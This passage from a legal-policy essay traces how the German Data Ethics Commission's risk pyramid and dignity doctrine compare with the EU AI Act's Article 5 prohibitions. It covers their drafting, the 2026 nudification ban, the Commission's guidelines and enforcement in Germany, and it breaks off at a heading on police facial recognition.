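After the German opinion appeared, several people tried to promote it in Brussels. Within a fortnight, the consumer federation vzbv, whose director had sat on the commission, published *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), which turned the opinion into demands on European lawmakers. In April, vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) assessed how far the federal government and the European Commission had taken up the recommendations. Meyer reported that AlgorithmWatch expected the proposals to reach European level soon, partly because Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, was German and had promised rules on AI. The prediction proved partly right, although her nationality was weak evidence for it.

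On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper that prepares legislation. It names the Data Ethics Commission and summarises its five levels of risk, which run from no regulation of the most harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. This passage is the clearest documentary link between the German opinion and European policy.

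The context weakens this evidence, though. The European Commission cited the pyramid in a list of national initiatives, alongside a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, and warned that separate national rules could divide the single market. It used the pyramid to show that Europe needed common rules rather than to offer a model for them.

The White Paper's own scheme was much simpler. New mandatory requirements would apply only to high-risk applications, and an application would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use created significant risks. A hospital's appointment system would not normally count, because healthcare is a risky sector but scheduling appointments is not a risky use. Some applications, such as recruitment software and remote biometric identification (for example, recognising faces in a public square), would always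 count as high-risk. The White Paper mentioned dignity among Europe's values but proposed no list of banned uses. It set out specific requirements for remote biometric identification rather than a ban, and announced a public debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify its use.

The German government replied in June 2020, shortly before it took over the presidency of the Council of the EU. It supported risk-based regulation but found the division into high-risk and other applications too crude. It objected that the double test could miss dangerous uses in sectors not on the list, and asked for a more finely graded scheme. The central idea of the pyramid had thus become the official position of a member state.

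### How much of the pyramid was German

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which had more risk levels than the White Paper and prohibitions at the top. In *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, Wendehorst found that the proposal reflected many of the points her Data Ethics Commission had made, including the structure and the risk-based approach. But she warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not hide "very important differences". Under the proposal, companies would assess most high-risk systems themselves, and people affected by a decision would get neither an explanation nor individual rights against the operator.

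By 2024 Wendehorst was more confident. She told her audience that EU lawmakers had followed the Data Ethics Commission's theoretical concepts and had done far more than Germany to carry out its recommendations. As co-chair she has an interest in this account, and she cited no drafting document that confirms it. Her 2021 comparison is more useful evidence because it also lists what the drafters left out.

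The people involved could certainly have passed the ideas on. Nemitz worked in the justice department in Brussels and Woopen advised the European Commission, but the department for digital policy led the work on the White Paper and the Act. The similar wording is weak evidence of influence. BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from the federal data protection commissioner on the day the report was published, translated the top level as "unacceptable" potential for damage. The Act's top level is "unacceptable" risk, but the European expert group had used the same adjective in June 2019, and it is the obvious English word.

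EU product law is at least as likely a source for the general approach. Since 1993 it has sorted medical devices into four classes, with stricter checks for a pacemaker than for a bandage. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the 2021 proposal would require producers of high-risk AI to meet set standards and procedures before selling their products and then add the CE mark, which manufacturers already put on toys and machinery. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes the proposal's purpose as making the regulatory burden proportionate to risk, an idea that officials in Brussels did not need to get from a German commission.

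However, the classes for medical devices end with the strictest checks, while the German pyramid ends with a ban. The White Paper had two levels and no ban. Between that paper and the proposal, Germany asked for finer grading, and the European Commission knew of a model that had it. Germany therefore probably influenced the shape of the scheme, though the prohibitions could just as plausibly have come from the expert group's call to ban mass scoring. Nothing in this exchange shows that the European Commission also adopted the German view of dignity as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Copying the pyramid would not have carried that view over, because the Data Ethics Commission had not built it into the top level.

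## How the AI Act's prohibited practices were written

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it put four bans in the top tier of its risk scheme. The Union adopted eight in 2024 and added two more in 2026. All are in Article 5. The drafting papers for Article 5 are more informative than those for vehicle law, partly because a Commission official explained to national governments what each of the original bans was meant to protect.

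### The Commission's four bans

The proposal prohibited AI that manipulates people subliminally, and AI that exploits the weaknesses of children, the elderly or disabled people. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021) reported an example of manipulation given by Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, in which a toy with a voice assistant talks a child into doing something dangerous. The proposal also prohibited social scoring by public authorities, or rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour. The fourth ban covered police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a database. According to GRC World Forums, the Commission dropped a general ban on indiscriminate surveillance before publishing the proposal.

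Kilian Gross, from the Commission's digital policy department, presented the bans to officials from the member states that September. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021) lists human dignity first among the rights that each ban protects. This is less significant than it looks, because the lists largely follow the order of the Charter, where dignity is Article 1, and Gross did not explain how any of the practices violates it.

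He identified the Union's directive on unfair commercial practices as the legal model and noted that European broadcasting law already prohibited subliminal techniques. He wrote that the bans were "deliberately narrow" to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation. A German court would not define a violation of dignity narrowly for the sake of innovation.

Gross called three of the bans absolute because they had no exceptions. But the two on manipulation and vulnerability applied only if the system caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. One of his examples was a care robot that forces old people to follow their daily routine. The robot treats them as things to be managed, which is close to what the object formula forbids. Yet the ban would cover it only if the coercion was likely to harm them. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, a critique of the proposal, found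 that the ban on manipulation reached only a very rare and narrow set of practices.

### What Germany asked for

Germany's government changed while the Council was discussing the proposal. The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats stated in their November 2021 coalition agreement that European law must rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* quoted Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, who welcomed this as great support for a ban across the Union.

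The coalition wanted to go further than the Commission had proposed, but it argued mainly for a right to anonymity. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) quotes the coalition's passage, which rejects biometric surveillance and calls for this right in public and on the internet. Such a right is closer to informational self-determination, which the state may restrict, than to the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law.

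The German government then had trouble agreeing on a position. In March 2022, a senior justice ministry official told a Bundestag committee that Germany would not use remote biometric identification itself, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported. In September, Germany reserved its position on the subject because "final discussions are still ongoing", according to its written comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* describes a position paper with the compromise that police should not identify people live but investigators should be allowed to search existing footage. Basic Thinking called this a breach of the coalition treaty.

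In November AlgorithmWatch (2022) wrote to the government on behalf of 24 civil society organisations, listing four gaps in the ban in the Council's draft: it covered only live identification, it applied only to law enforcement, it had several exceptions, and governments could avoid it by invoking national security. AlgorithmWatch reported, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*, that sources in government and parliament blamed the German interior ministry for demands to weaken the limits on biometric identification and exempt more police uses. The sources were anonymous and AlgorithmWatch was campaigning for a full ban, but the account fits Germany's hesitation in September.

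On 6 December 2022 the member states unanimously adopted a common position. It kept the ban on live identification in principle but, as heise online's *AI Regulation* reported, would have let police and border guards use biometric surveillance in many cases. Germany voted for it, and the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) supports the text, mentioning only "some need for improvements". A month later, Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use* described Germany as closer to Parliament's negotiators than to other governments on biometrics and predictive policing. Germany therefore wanted stricter limits than most member states but had accepted exceptions that its own coalition treaty ruled out.

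### From four bans to eight

Most of the additions came from Parliament. In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, García Majado traces the four new bans to Parliament's amendments and notes that the Council only proposed changes to existing bans. The new bans covered crime prediction, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the board of national data protection authorities had already recommended further bans in a joint opinion in June 2021.

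Brando Benifei, an Italian, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian, steered the Act through Parliament. *Artificial intelligence act*, an early parliamentary briefing, lists Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, among the negotiators for the political groups. The centre-right European People's Party, which includes Germany's CDU and CSU, wanted exceptions to the ban on live identification, but its amendments failed, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. German members were therefore probably on both sides of the dispute.

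On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) gave the result on facial recognition as 335 to 235. Parliament wanted to prohibit live identification in public places for everyone, without exceptions, and to prohibit searches of recorded footage unless a court had authorised them for a serious crime.

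Parliament lost both points in the negotiations with the Council, which ended in December 2023. It kept its four new bans, though most became narrower. The ban on emotion recognition no longer covered police and border control, and the ban on crime prediction no longer covered groups of people or predictions that also use a person's criminal record. García Majado connects these changes with the interests of member states whose police already used such tools.

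Other changes broadened the Commission's original bans. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies as well as public authorities. The ban on manipulation now covers deception that people can perceive, and the list of vulnerabilities now includes a person's social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty.

Recital 28 gives the lawmakers' general reason for the prohibitions. In the wording on the European Commission's *Recital 28* page, manipulative, exploitative and social control practices are "particularly harmful and abusive" and contradict respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, as well as the rights in the Charter. Dignity was therefore one of the reasons, but the recital doesn't show how much it mattered, because the lawmakers named harm in the same sentence. In recital 31, they wrote more specifically that social scoring may violate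 the right to dignity and non-discrimination.

García Majado argues that Article 5 works as an irrebuttable presumption. Lawmakers decided in advance that these practices have no acceptable use, so a company cannot defend a banned system by proving that it does more good than harm. In this respect the bans resemble the German guarantee. But she also describes Article 5 as a balance between fundamental rights and innovation. Lawmakers struck that balance when they wrote the definitions, as the conditions and exceptions show.

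### The legal elements

The table summarises the eight bans of 2024, using the text from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* and INNOQ's *Chapter II*. The last column is an assessment of whether the object formula would explain each ban.

| Practice | What the ban covers | Harm threshold | Exceptions | Object formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and lead people to decisions they would not otherwise take | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None | Explains the conduct, but not the threshold |
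| Exploiting vulnerability | Using someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to materially distort their behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None | Explains the conduct, but not the threshold |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by social behaviour or personal characteristics | Unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate | None | Partly |
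| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that someone will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | None | Support for a human assessment already based on objective facts | Yes |
| Face scraping | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras | None | None | Hardly |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions in workplaces and education | None | Medical or safety reasons | Partly |
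| Biometric categorisation | Inferring an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; categorising biometric data in law enforcement | Yes, but not the police exception |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in publicly accessible spaces | None | Searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats, suspects of listed crimes | Hardly |

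### Manipulation and vulnerability

The final ban on manipulation clearly resembles the consumer law that Gross had mentioned. The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices defines distorting consumers' behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Article 5 uses nearly the same words. Together with Gross's explanation, this is strong evidence that the rule came from consumer law.

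Kant would have recognised manipulation as wrong because it bypasses a person's judgement and uses them for an end they have not agreed to. But the AI Act's ban on manipulation also requires significant harm. Under Recital 29 of the Act, the harm may accumulate over time, and the company need not have intended it.

Suppose an app pretends to be in love with a lonely widower so that he keeps paying five euros a month. It deceives him about something that matters deeply to him. If he can easily afford the fee and enjoys the conversations, there may be no significant harm, in which case the ban would not apply. Under the object formula, his contentment and the size of the fee would not determine whether the app violated his dignity. A German court would also need a threshold, since it would not treat every lie as a violation of dignity, but it would ask what kind of treatment this is and whether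 it denies his standing as a subject.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability has the same threshold. It does not require deception, so it can apply even if the victim knows exactly what the system is doing. Gross's examples included applications that use random rewards, as gambling does, to make children dependent.

### Scoring people and predicting crimes

Gross illustrated social scoring with a tax authority that selects people for inspection partly based on their social media posts, and a welfare office that suspects housing benefit fraud mainly because a household uses little water. The ban's condition about unrelated contexts resembles an objection in the 1983 census judgment, which relied on informational self-determination to oppose using answers collected for statistics for administrative purposes. The other condition, about unjustified or disproportionate treatment, adds a proportionality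 test to the ban.

The microcensus order of 1969 is stricter than Article 5 in one way, because it bars the state from compiling a catalogue of someone's personality at all. An authority that compiled one would breach Article 5's ban on social scoring only once the score led to worse treatment for somebody.

The ban on crime prediction fits the object formula best. As in the aircraft judgment, treating people as subjects means holding them responsible for what they have chosen to do. Using software to mark a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and personality means blaming him for a choice he hasn't made. The data protection authorities used very similar reasoning in their 2021 joint opinion, arguing that such predictions objectify the person concerned and affect the essence of the right to dignity.

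This is the closest the drafting papers come to the German formula. It does not prove German influence, since the authorities relied on the Charter and Kant's influence extends well beyond Germany. The lawmakers themselves justified the ban by the presumption of innocence. The condition that a prediction rest "solely" on profiling also has a French precedent, the 1978 rule on automated decisions.

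The exception for human assessments would not trouble a German lawyer much. If a detective already has a fingerprint and uses software to help evaluate it, the police are investigating something a particular person may have done. The exception depends on the kind of act involved, not on how badly the police want a result. But it leaves open how much the facts must contribute before a prediction no longer rests solely on a profile.

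### Faces, feelings and categories

The ban on face scraping is the most absolute of the eight prohibitions because it has no harm threshold and no exceptions. Yet the object formula hardly explains it. A company that copies a holiday photograph from a public website does little to the person in it, who may never find out. The danger comes from the size of the database, which could let anyone with access identify nearly everybody. An absolute ban can therefore have a practical reason, such as the difficulty of controlling a database once it exists.

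Emotion recognition comes closer to the core of private life protected by German constitutional law, which includes a person's feelings. But the lawmakers gave different reasons in recital 44. They doubted that the systems work, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they pointed to the imbalance of power at work and in schools. García Majado objects that both reasons apply at least as strongly to policing and migration, where the Act permits the technology. The reliability argument would also no longer apply if the systems became accurate, even though greater accuracy would make them more intrusive and so strengthen an argument from dignity.

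In 1954, Germany's highest criminal court held that using a lie detector on a defendant violated dignity, even with his consent. In 1998, the same court dropped that objection to voluntary tests but still rejected them because it found them worthless as evidence. Article 5's drafters relied on reasons closer to those in the 1998 ruling.

The medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition depend on the system's purpose. Under German doctrine, a good purpose cannot justify a violation of dignity, so a German court would have to find that reading a patient's emotions to treat her is a different kind of act from reading an employee's to rank her. That is plausible for medicine but less so for safety, since an employer could monitor the same worker with the same camera to protect her or to rank her.

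Using people's faces to sort them by race, religion or sexuality reduces them to examples of a type, and most Germans would see why the state must not do this without having the object formula explained. But the list of characteristics closely follows the GDPR's list of specially protected data, so its wording probably comes from data protection law. Parliament had proposed a longer list that included gender and citizenship status (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

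The exception for law enforcement is hard to reconcile with Article 1(1) of the German Basic Law. The ban in *Article 5* does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". German dignity doctrine binds the state first, but here the Act restricts shops more than the police. It also bars employers from using emotion recognition on staff, while allowing the police to use it on suspects if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

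### Live identification by the police

The Act bans law enforcement from using live biometric identification, but García Majado points out that companies may still sell the systems, unlike systems for the other seven prohibited practices. The ban does not cover private uses, which data protection law governs. In 2021 Gross gave the example of the Danish football club Brøndby, which used live facial recognition to keep banned supporters out of its stadium. Gross also placed searches of recorded footage, such as those after the G20 summit in Hamburg, outside the ban.

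Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects of listed serious crimes. The 2021 proposal required a maximum sentence of at least three years for those crimes, and the final text requires four. According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, a court or independent authority must normally authorise the use beforehand, after the police have assessed the effects on fundamental rights. In an emergency, the police can begin without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. The use must be proportionate and limited in time, area and the people it targets.

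The Future of Privacy Forum calls these exceptions narrow in its article on live identification, part of its series on the bans, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A recent paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag argues instead that they leave the ban with little force, and that the gaps in the Act conflict with the protection of dignity.

German case law gives this dignity argument only limited support. The Federal Constitutional Court has examined police scanning of car number plates under the right to informational self-determination, which allows proportionate intrusions. It would probably treat face recognition as a more serious intrusion of the same kind, unless the police used it to compile a nearly complete picture of someone's life. The Act's system of warrants and emergency rules also resembles the part of the Court's 2004 home surveillance judgment that deals with surveillance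 outside the absolutely protected core of private life. The Act still lets Germany and other member states adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification.

### Military uses, exports and the internal market

The Act excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 5 therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, the standard example for the top of the German pyramid. This exclusion looks strange in a dignity-based prohibition, since soldiers and intelligence services can treat people as objects as easily as the police can.

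The exclusion is poor evidence of what the lawmakers thought about dignity, though, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Union may have lacked the power to go further. Article 1(1) still binds the German armed forces, as the aircraft judgment showed.

Most of the AI Act's bans rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws for the internal market. The restrictions on police use of biometric identification, biometric categorisation and crime prediction rest on Article 16, on data protection. No treaty article gives the Union a general power to protect dignity. A legislator who wanted to ban social scoring across Europe for purely Kantian reasons would therefore still have had to present the ban as market regulation.

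The choice of legal basis still has practical effects. Article 5 deals with products and their users, so most of the bans apply when a company places a system on the European market, puts it into service or uses it. García Majado concludes that the Act does not prevent a company from supplying a prohibited system to customers outside the Union. A rule about dignity would apply wherever the people being scored live.

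### The 2026 ban on nudification

The Union's latest bans cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The Commission did not include either ban in the Digital Omnibus, its plan to simplify the AI rules. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several groups in Parliament and several governments proposed them. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links the May 2026 agreement to outrage earlier that year over nude images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

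Dignity was prominent in the debate. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that in this battle "dignity should always be on the winning side". Michael McNamara, the Irish member who negotiated for Parliament's civil liberties committee, said AI must never be used "to humiliate, exploit or endanger people". Lagodinsky appealed to dignity, but nothing indicates that he or the German government originated the ban.

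The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. For child abuse material, consent is irrelevant, and the only exception is for people with a legal right to handle it, such as investigators or people testing a system's safety.

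Neither ban requires proof of harm. If a company makes a nude image of an employee and nobody else sees it, she may suffer no distress or damage to her reputation, but the company has still broken the rule. The object formula explains this well, because the wrong lies in using her body as material without asking her. In recital 11, however, the lawmakers cited lasting psychological harm and large-scale abuse as well as a severe risk to victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life.

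Under the 2026 amendment, an adult can agree to almost any image, which makes the ban closer to personal autonomy than to the strictest German view of dignity. German courts took that stricter view in the laserdrome case, where they held that players could not waive dignity for entertainment.

The rule on synthetic child abuse material is closer to the laserdrome case, because it applies even if no real child appears in the image. The lawmakers feared that such material would normalise sexual violence against children. The German judges had a similar worry about the laser game's effect on players' attitudes, but the consequence the lawmakers feared is much graver and easier to believe.

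The duties of companies that supply the systems come from risk regulation. A company breaks the rule if it designs a system to make such images. A company that offers a general image generator breaks it only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so some forbidden images may still get through without the supplier breaking the rule. The lawmakers also defended both bans as proportionate restrictions on free expression and business, whereas a German court that had found a violation of dignity would not weigh it against either.

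The amendment rests on both dignity and harm. Dignity best explains why the conduct is wrong even without proof of damage, while the supplier's liability depends on foreseeable risk. The definition of the conduct is narrower than dignity would suggest, because it depends on which body parts are visible. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin on AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. The ban does not cover these images, though some of the women may experience them as a serious violation.

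The Act also excludes purely personal use. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate is not a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses a system professionally or on behalf of an organisation. The Act can stop companies from offering him the app, but any case against him has to rely on other law, even though he does the same thing to her as a deployer would.

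## How the prohibitions are interpreted and enforced

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them, as Article 96 requires, but it had approved only the content of a draft. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The translations came out on 29 July, so companies had to obey the bans for almost six months with only a draft to explain them.

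The final guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret Article 5 authoritatively. The Court has not yet ruled on the bans, so national authorities have little besides the guidelines to start from. The guidelines also cover only the original eight bans. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that they do not cover the bans on sexual images and child abuse material, which took effect in December 2026.

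### Where the guidelines invoke dignity

The Commission comes closest to the object formula in its guidelines on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability. *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the guidelines by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these two bans protect dignity under Article 1 of the Charter and are meant to stop systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The phrase resembles Dürig's formula, but it could again have come from Kant alone. The guidelines also treat individual autonomy as an essential part of dignity, whereas the German judges in the laserdrome case used dignity to override the players' choice.

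In the regulator's summary, dignity is also among the reasons for the bans on social scoring and emotion recognition, and using biometric data to sort people by sexual or political orientation violates dignity. The concerns listed for face scraping are privacy and data protection, and those for live identification are private life, constant surveillance and freedom of assembly. The summary gives no dignity-based reason for the ban on crime prediction, although the data protection authorities had argued in 2021 that such predictions objectify people.

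Dignity explains the purpose of several bans, but it does not decide individual cases. To decide them, the Commission breaks each ban into conditions, and a practice is prohibited only if it meets them all. For manipulation, one condition is a threshold of significant harm. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the Commission wants authorities to judge case by case, considering context and the precautionary principle, and to read exclusions such as the military one narrowly. Most systems that fall under an exception to a ban still count as high-risk, the next level down in the Act's risk scheme.

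According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems as well as to systems built for a banned purpose, and it expects suppliers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. It divides responsibility between supplier and user according to who is best placed to prevent the problem, as product safety law usually does.

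### Emotion recognition in a call centre

The guidelines illustrate the conditions with a pair of examples about a call centre that uses software to detect anger in a voice. The centre uses it on its staff in the first example and on customers who call in the second.

| Condition of the ban | Software scores the staff | Software scores the callers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
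| The system infers emotions from biometric data | Yes, from the voice | Yes, from the voice |
| It does so in the area of the workplace | Yes | No, because the callers do not work there |
| No medical or safety reason applies | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Prohibited | Not prohibited by Article 5, but high-risk |

The first condition covers employers as well as software firms, because the ban extends to use. The Commission interprets the workplace broadly, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains, to include virtual workplaces and the whole employment relationship from recruitment to dismissal. A call-centre agent working from home therefore has the same protection as one in an office.

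The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's interpretation, an employer cannot avoid the ban by saying it wants to look after its staff. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of well-being, such as detecting stress or burnout. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it to prevent fraud or protect property. The ban also has no exception for staff who consent.

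For callers, only the third condition is not met. Bird & Bird's *New EU AI Act guidelines* adds the Commission's requirement that the call centre not track its employees' emotions at the same time. This is hard to guarantee because every call includes an employee's voice as well as the caller's. The Commission asks only that "no employees are being tracked and there are sufficient safeguards". A supervisor could also rank agents by how angry their callers become. The software would not infer the agents' emotions, but it would still put them under much of the pressure that the ban was meant to prevent.

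The rules treat staff and callers differently because of the imbalance of power at work. An agent who objects to the software may lose her job, while a caller can hang up. This is a good reason for a labour law, but a rule based on dignity would not separate the two groups, because the software does the same thing to both. The caller may not know that software is scoring her voice, and she can't easily go elsewhere if the call centre belongs to her bank or health insurer.

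The treatment of written messages is even harder to explain by dignity. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from text. If the agent moves from telephone calls to online chat, her employer may use software that looks for anger in her messages. Her boss and her feelings are the same, but the two cases are treated differently because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which does not include her typed words.

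A German court would probably not find a violation of Article 1(1) in either case. Irritation during a call about a phone bill is much less intimate than the conversations that the Federal Constitutional Court protected in 2004. The ban therefore gives staff more protection than the German guarantee would, but it does not cover callers, who must rely on other laws.

In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under the GDPR for analysing the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop the emotion analysis. The authority weighed the bank's interests against those of the people recorded, and required a separate weighing for employees because of their subordinate position. It therefore treated the imbalance of power as one factor to consider.

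### Authorities and fines

The bans applied for six months before anyone could enforce them. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible authorities, and the rules on fines took effect the same day. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

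An authority can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may make. But it isn't always obvious which authority is responsible. Under the Irish bill of February 2026, for example, the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion recognition at work, the central bank banned practices in finance, and the media regulator and the data protection commission would share responsibility for other prohibitions.

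Germany's implementing law, KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. On the same day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had become the market surveillance authority, the contact point for other countries and the central office for complaints. It monitors banned practices in its areas of responsibility, while financial firms answer to the financial regulator BaFin and media companies to the states' media authorities. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) criticises the lack of a binding procedure for resolving disagreements between these authorities. It also notes that KI-MIG adds no duties for companies beyond those in the AI Act, so Germany did not use the law to add its own bans.

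Enforcement is weaker against public bodies, for which Germany provides no fines. This is odd in a country whose dignity guarantee binds the state first. Simmons & Simmons doubts that the exemption is compatible with the AI Act, under which member states must decide "to what extent" they fine public authorities but arguably may not rule fines out.

The text of the law, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has other gaps:

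- If a state police force, school or court uses AI, the state's own authorities supervise it.
- If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal tax or customs office of a breach, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If they do not agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises an office in its own branch of government.
- A new chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of its president and vice-presidents, independently supervises high-risk systems for law enforcement, borders and justice. It may not review whether a particular use of biometric identification met the Act's conditions.

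A judge or another independent authority normally has to approve live identification beforehand, which makes the last of these less alarming than it looks. But the tax provision matters for social scoring, because one of the Commission's examples of that practice in 2021 involved a tax authority.

The Bundesnetzagentur may also lack the staff for its new work. Moraht (2026) reported in August, in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, that the federal government planned no further posts in the authority's department for services and platforms, although the authority had taken on several digital laws and already had far fewer staff than its calculated needs. Its online summary of the guidelines contains an error that more staff might have caught. The summary repeats the conditions for manipulation under the ban on exploiting vulnerability. A toy maker who relied on it could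 wrongly conclude that it may exploit children's weaknesses as long as it uses no deceptive techniques.

### Almost no cases

No fine, formal investigation or court ruling under Article 5 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found none a year after the bans began to apply. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. Such incidents fit the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models better than they fit Article 5.

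The absence of cases is partly due to the late appointment of authorities, but more to older law, under which data protection authorities had been pursuing some of the same conduct for years. The Italian authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a database of billions of faces from the internet, €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Some companies may also have quietly dropped doubtful products, but the absence of cases does not show how many did so, or how many banned systems are still in use.

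The bans on sexual images and child abuse material may produce cases sooner, because victims can usually see what someone has done to them. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these bans carry the same maximum fine as the others.

### Police data analysis and the 2023 judgment

Since there are no rulings on Article 5, the best guide to how a court might treat police AI is a German judgment on national law. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court decided complaints against the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg (1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20). Both laws let the police merge data from separate files and analyse them automatically to prevent serious crimes. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year with a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg's police had not yet used the power.

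The Court found both provisions unconstitutional because they violated the right to informational self-determination recognised in the 1983 census judgment. It did not apply the absolute bar in Article 1(1). It reasoned that analysing data is a separate intrusion from collecting it, because a computer can derive new knowledge about people from files that reveal little separately. A witness or burglary victim may also appear in the results despite having given the police no reason to take an interest in them.

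The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The Court thought that self-learning systems can make an intrusion especially serious, because they may develop patterns that officers cannot trace. It also considered an analysis more intrusive if a machine assesses how dangerous a person is. The police may carry out a serious intrusion only to protect particularly important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. If the legislature limits the data and the methods, lower thresholds are enough.

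The German judgment applies proportionality, which resembles a risk scheme more than the object formula. On crime prediction, the European text is more categorical. Under Article 5, police may not assess someone's risk of offending solely from a profile, however grave the crime they hope to prevent. The German judgment instead raises the threshold police must meet when a machine assesses a person. The Court would presumably still treat a nearly complete personality profile as a violation of dignity, as it indicated in 1969 and 1983, but it did not need that argument to strike down either law.

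The Court voided Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. It also explained what a valid provision would need, and Hesse rewrote its own that summer. The claim in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement* (Kolain, 2025) that nobody has so far found a constitutional way to use the Palantir software is therefore too pessimistic about the law. Whether the newer laws meet the standard is still disputed. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's law in 2022 and another against Bavaria's in July 2025. Both were still pending at the end of 2025.

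### Facial recognition by the police

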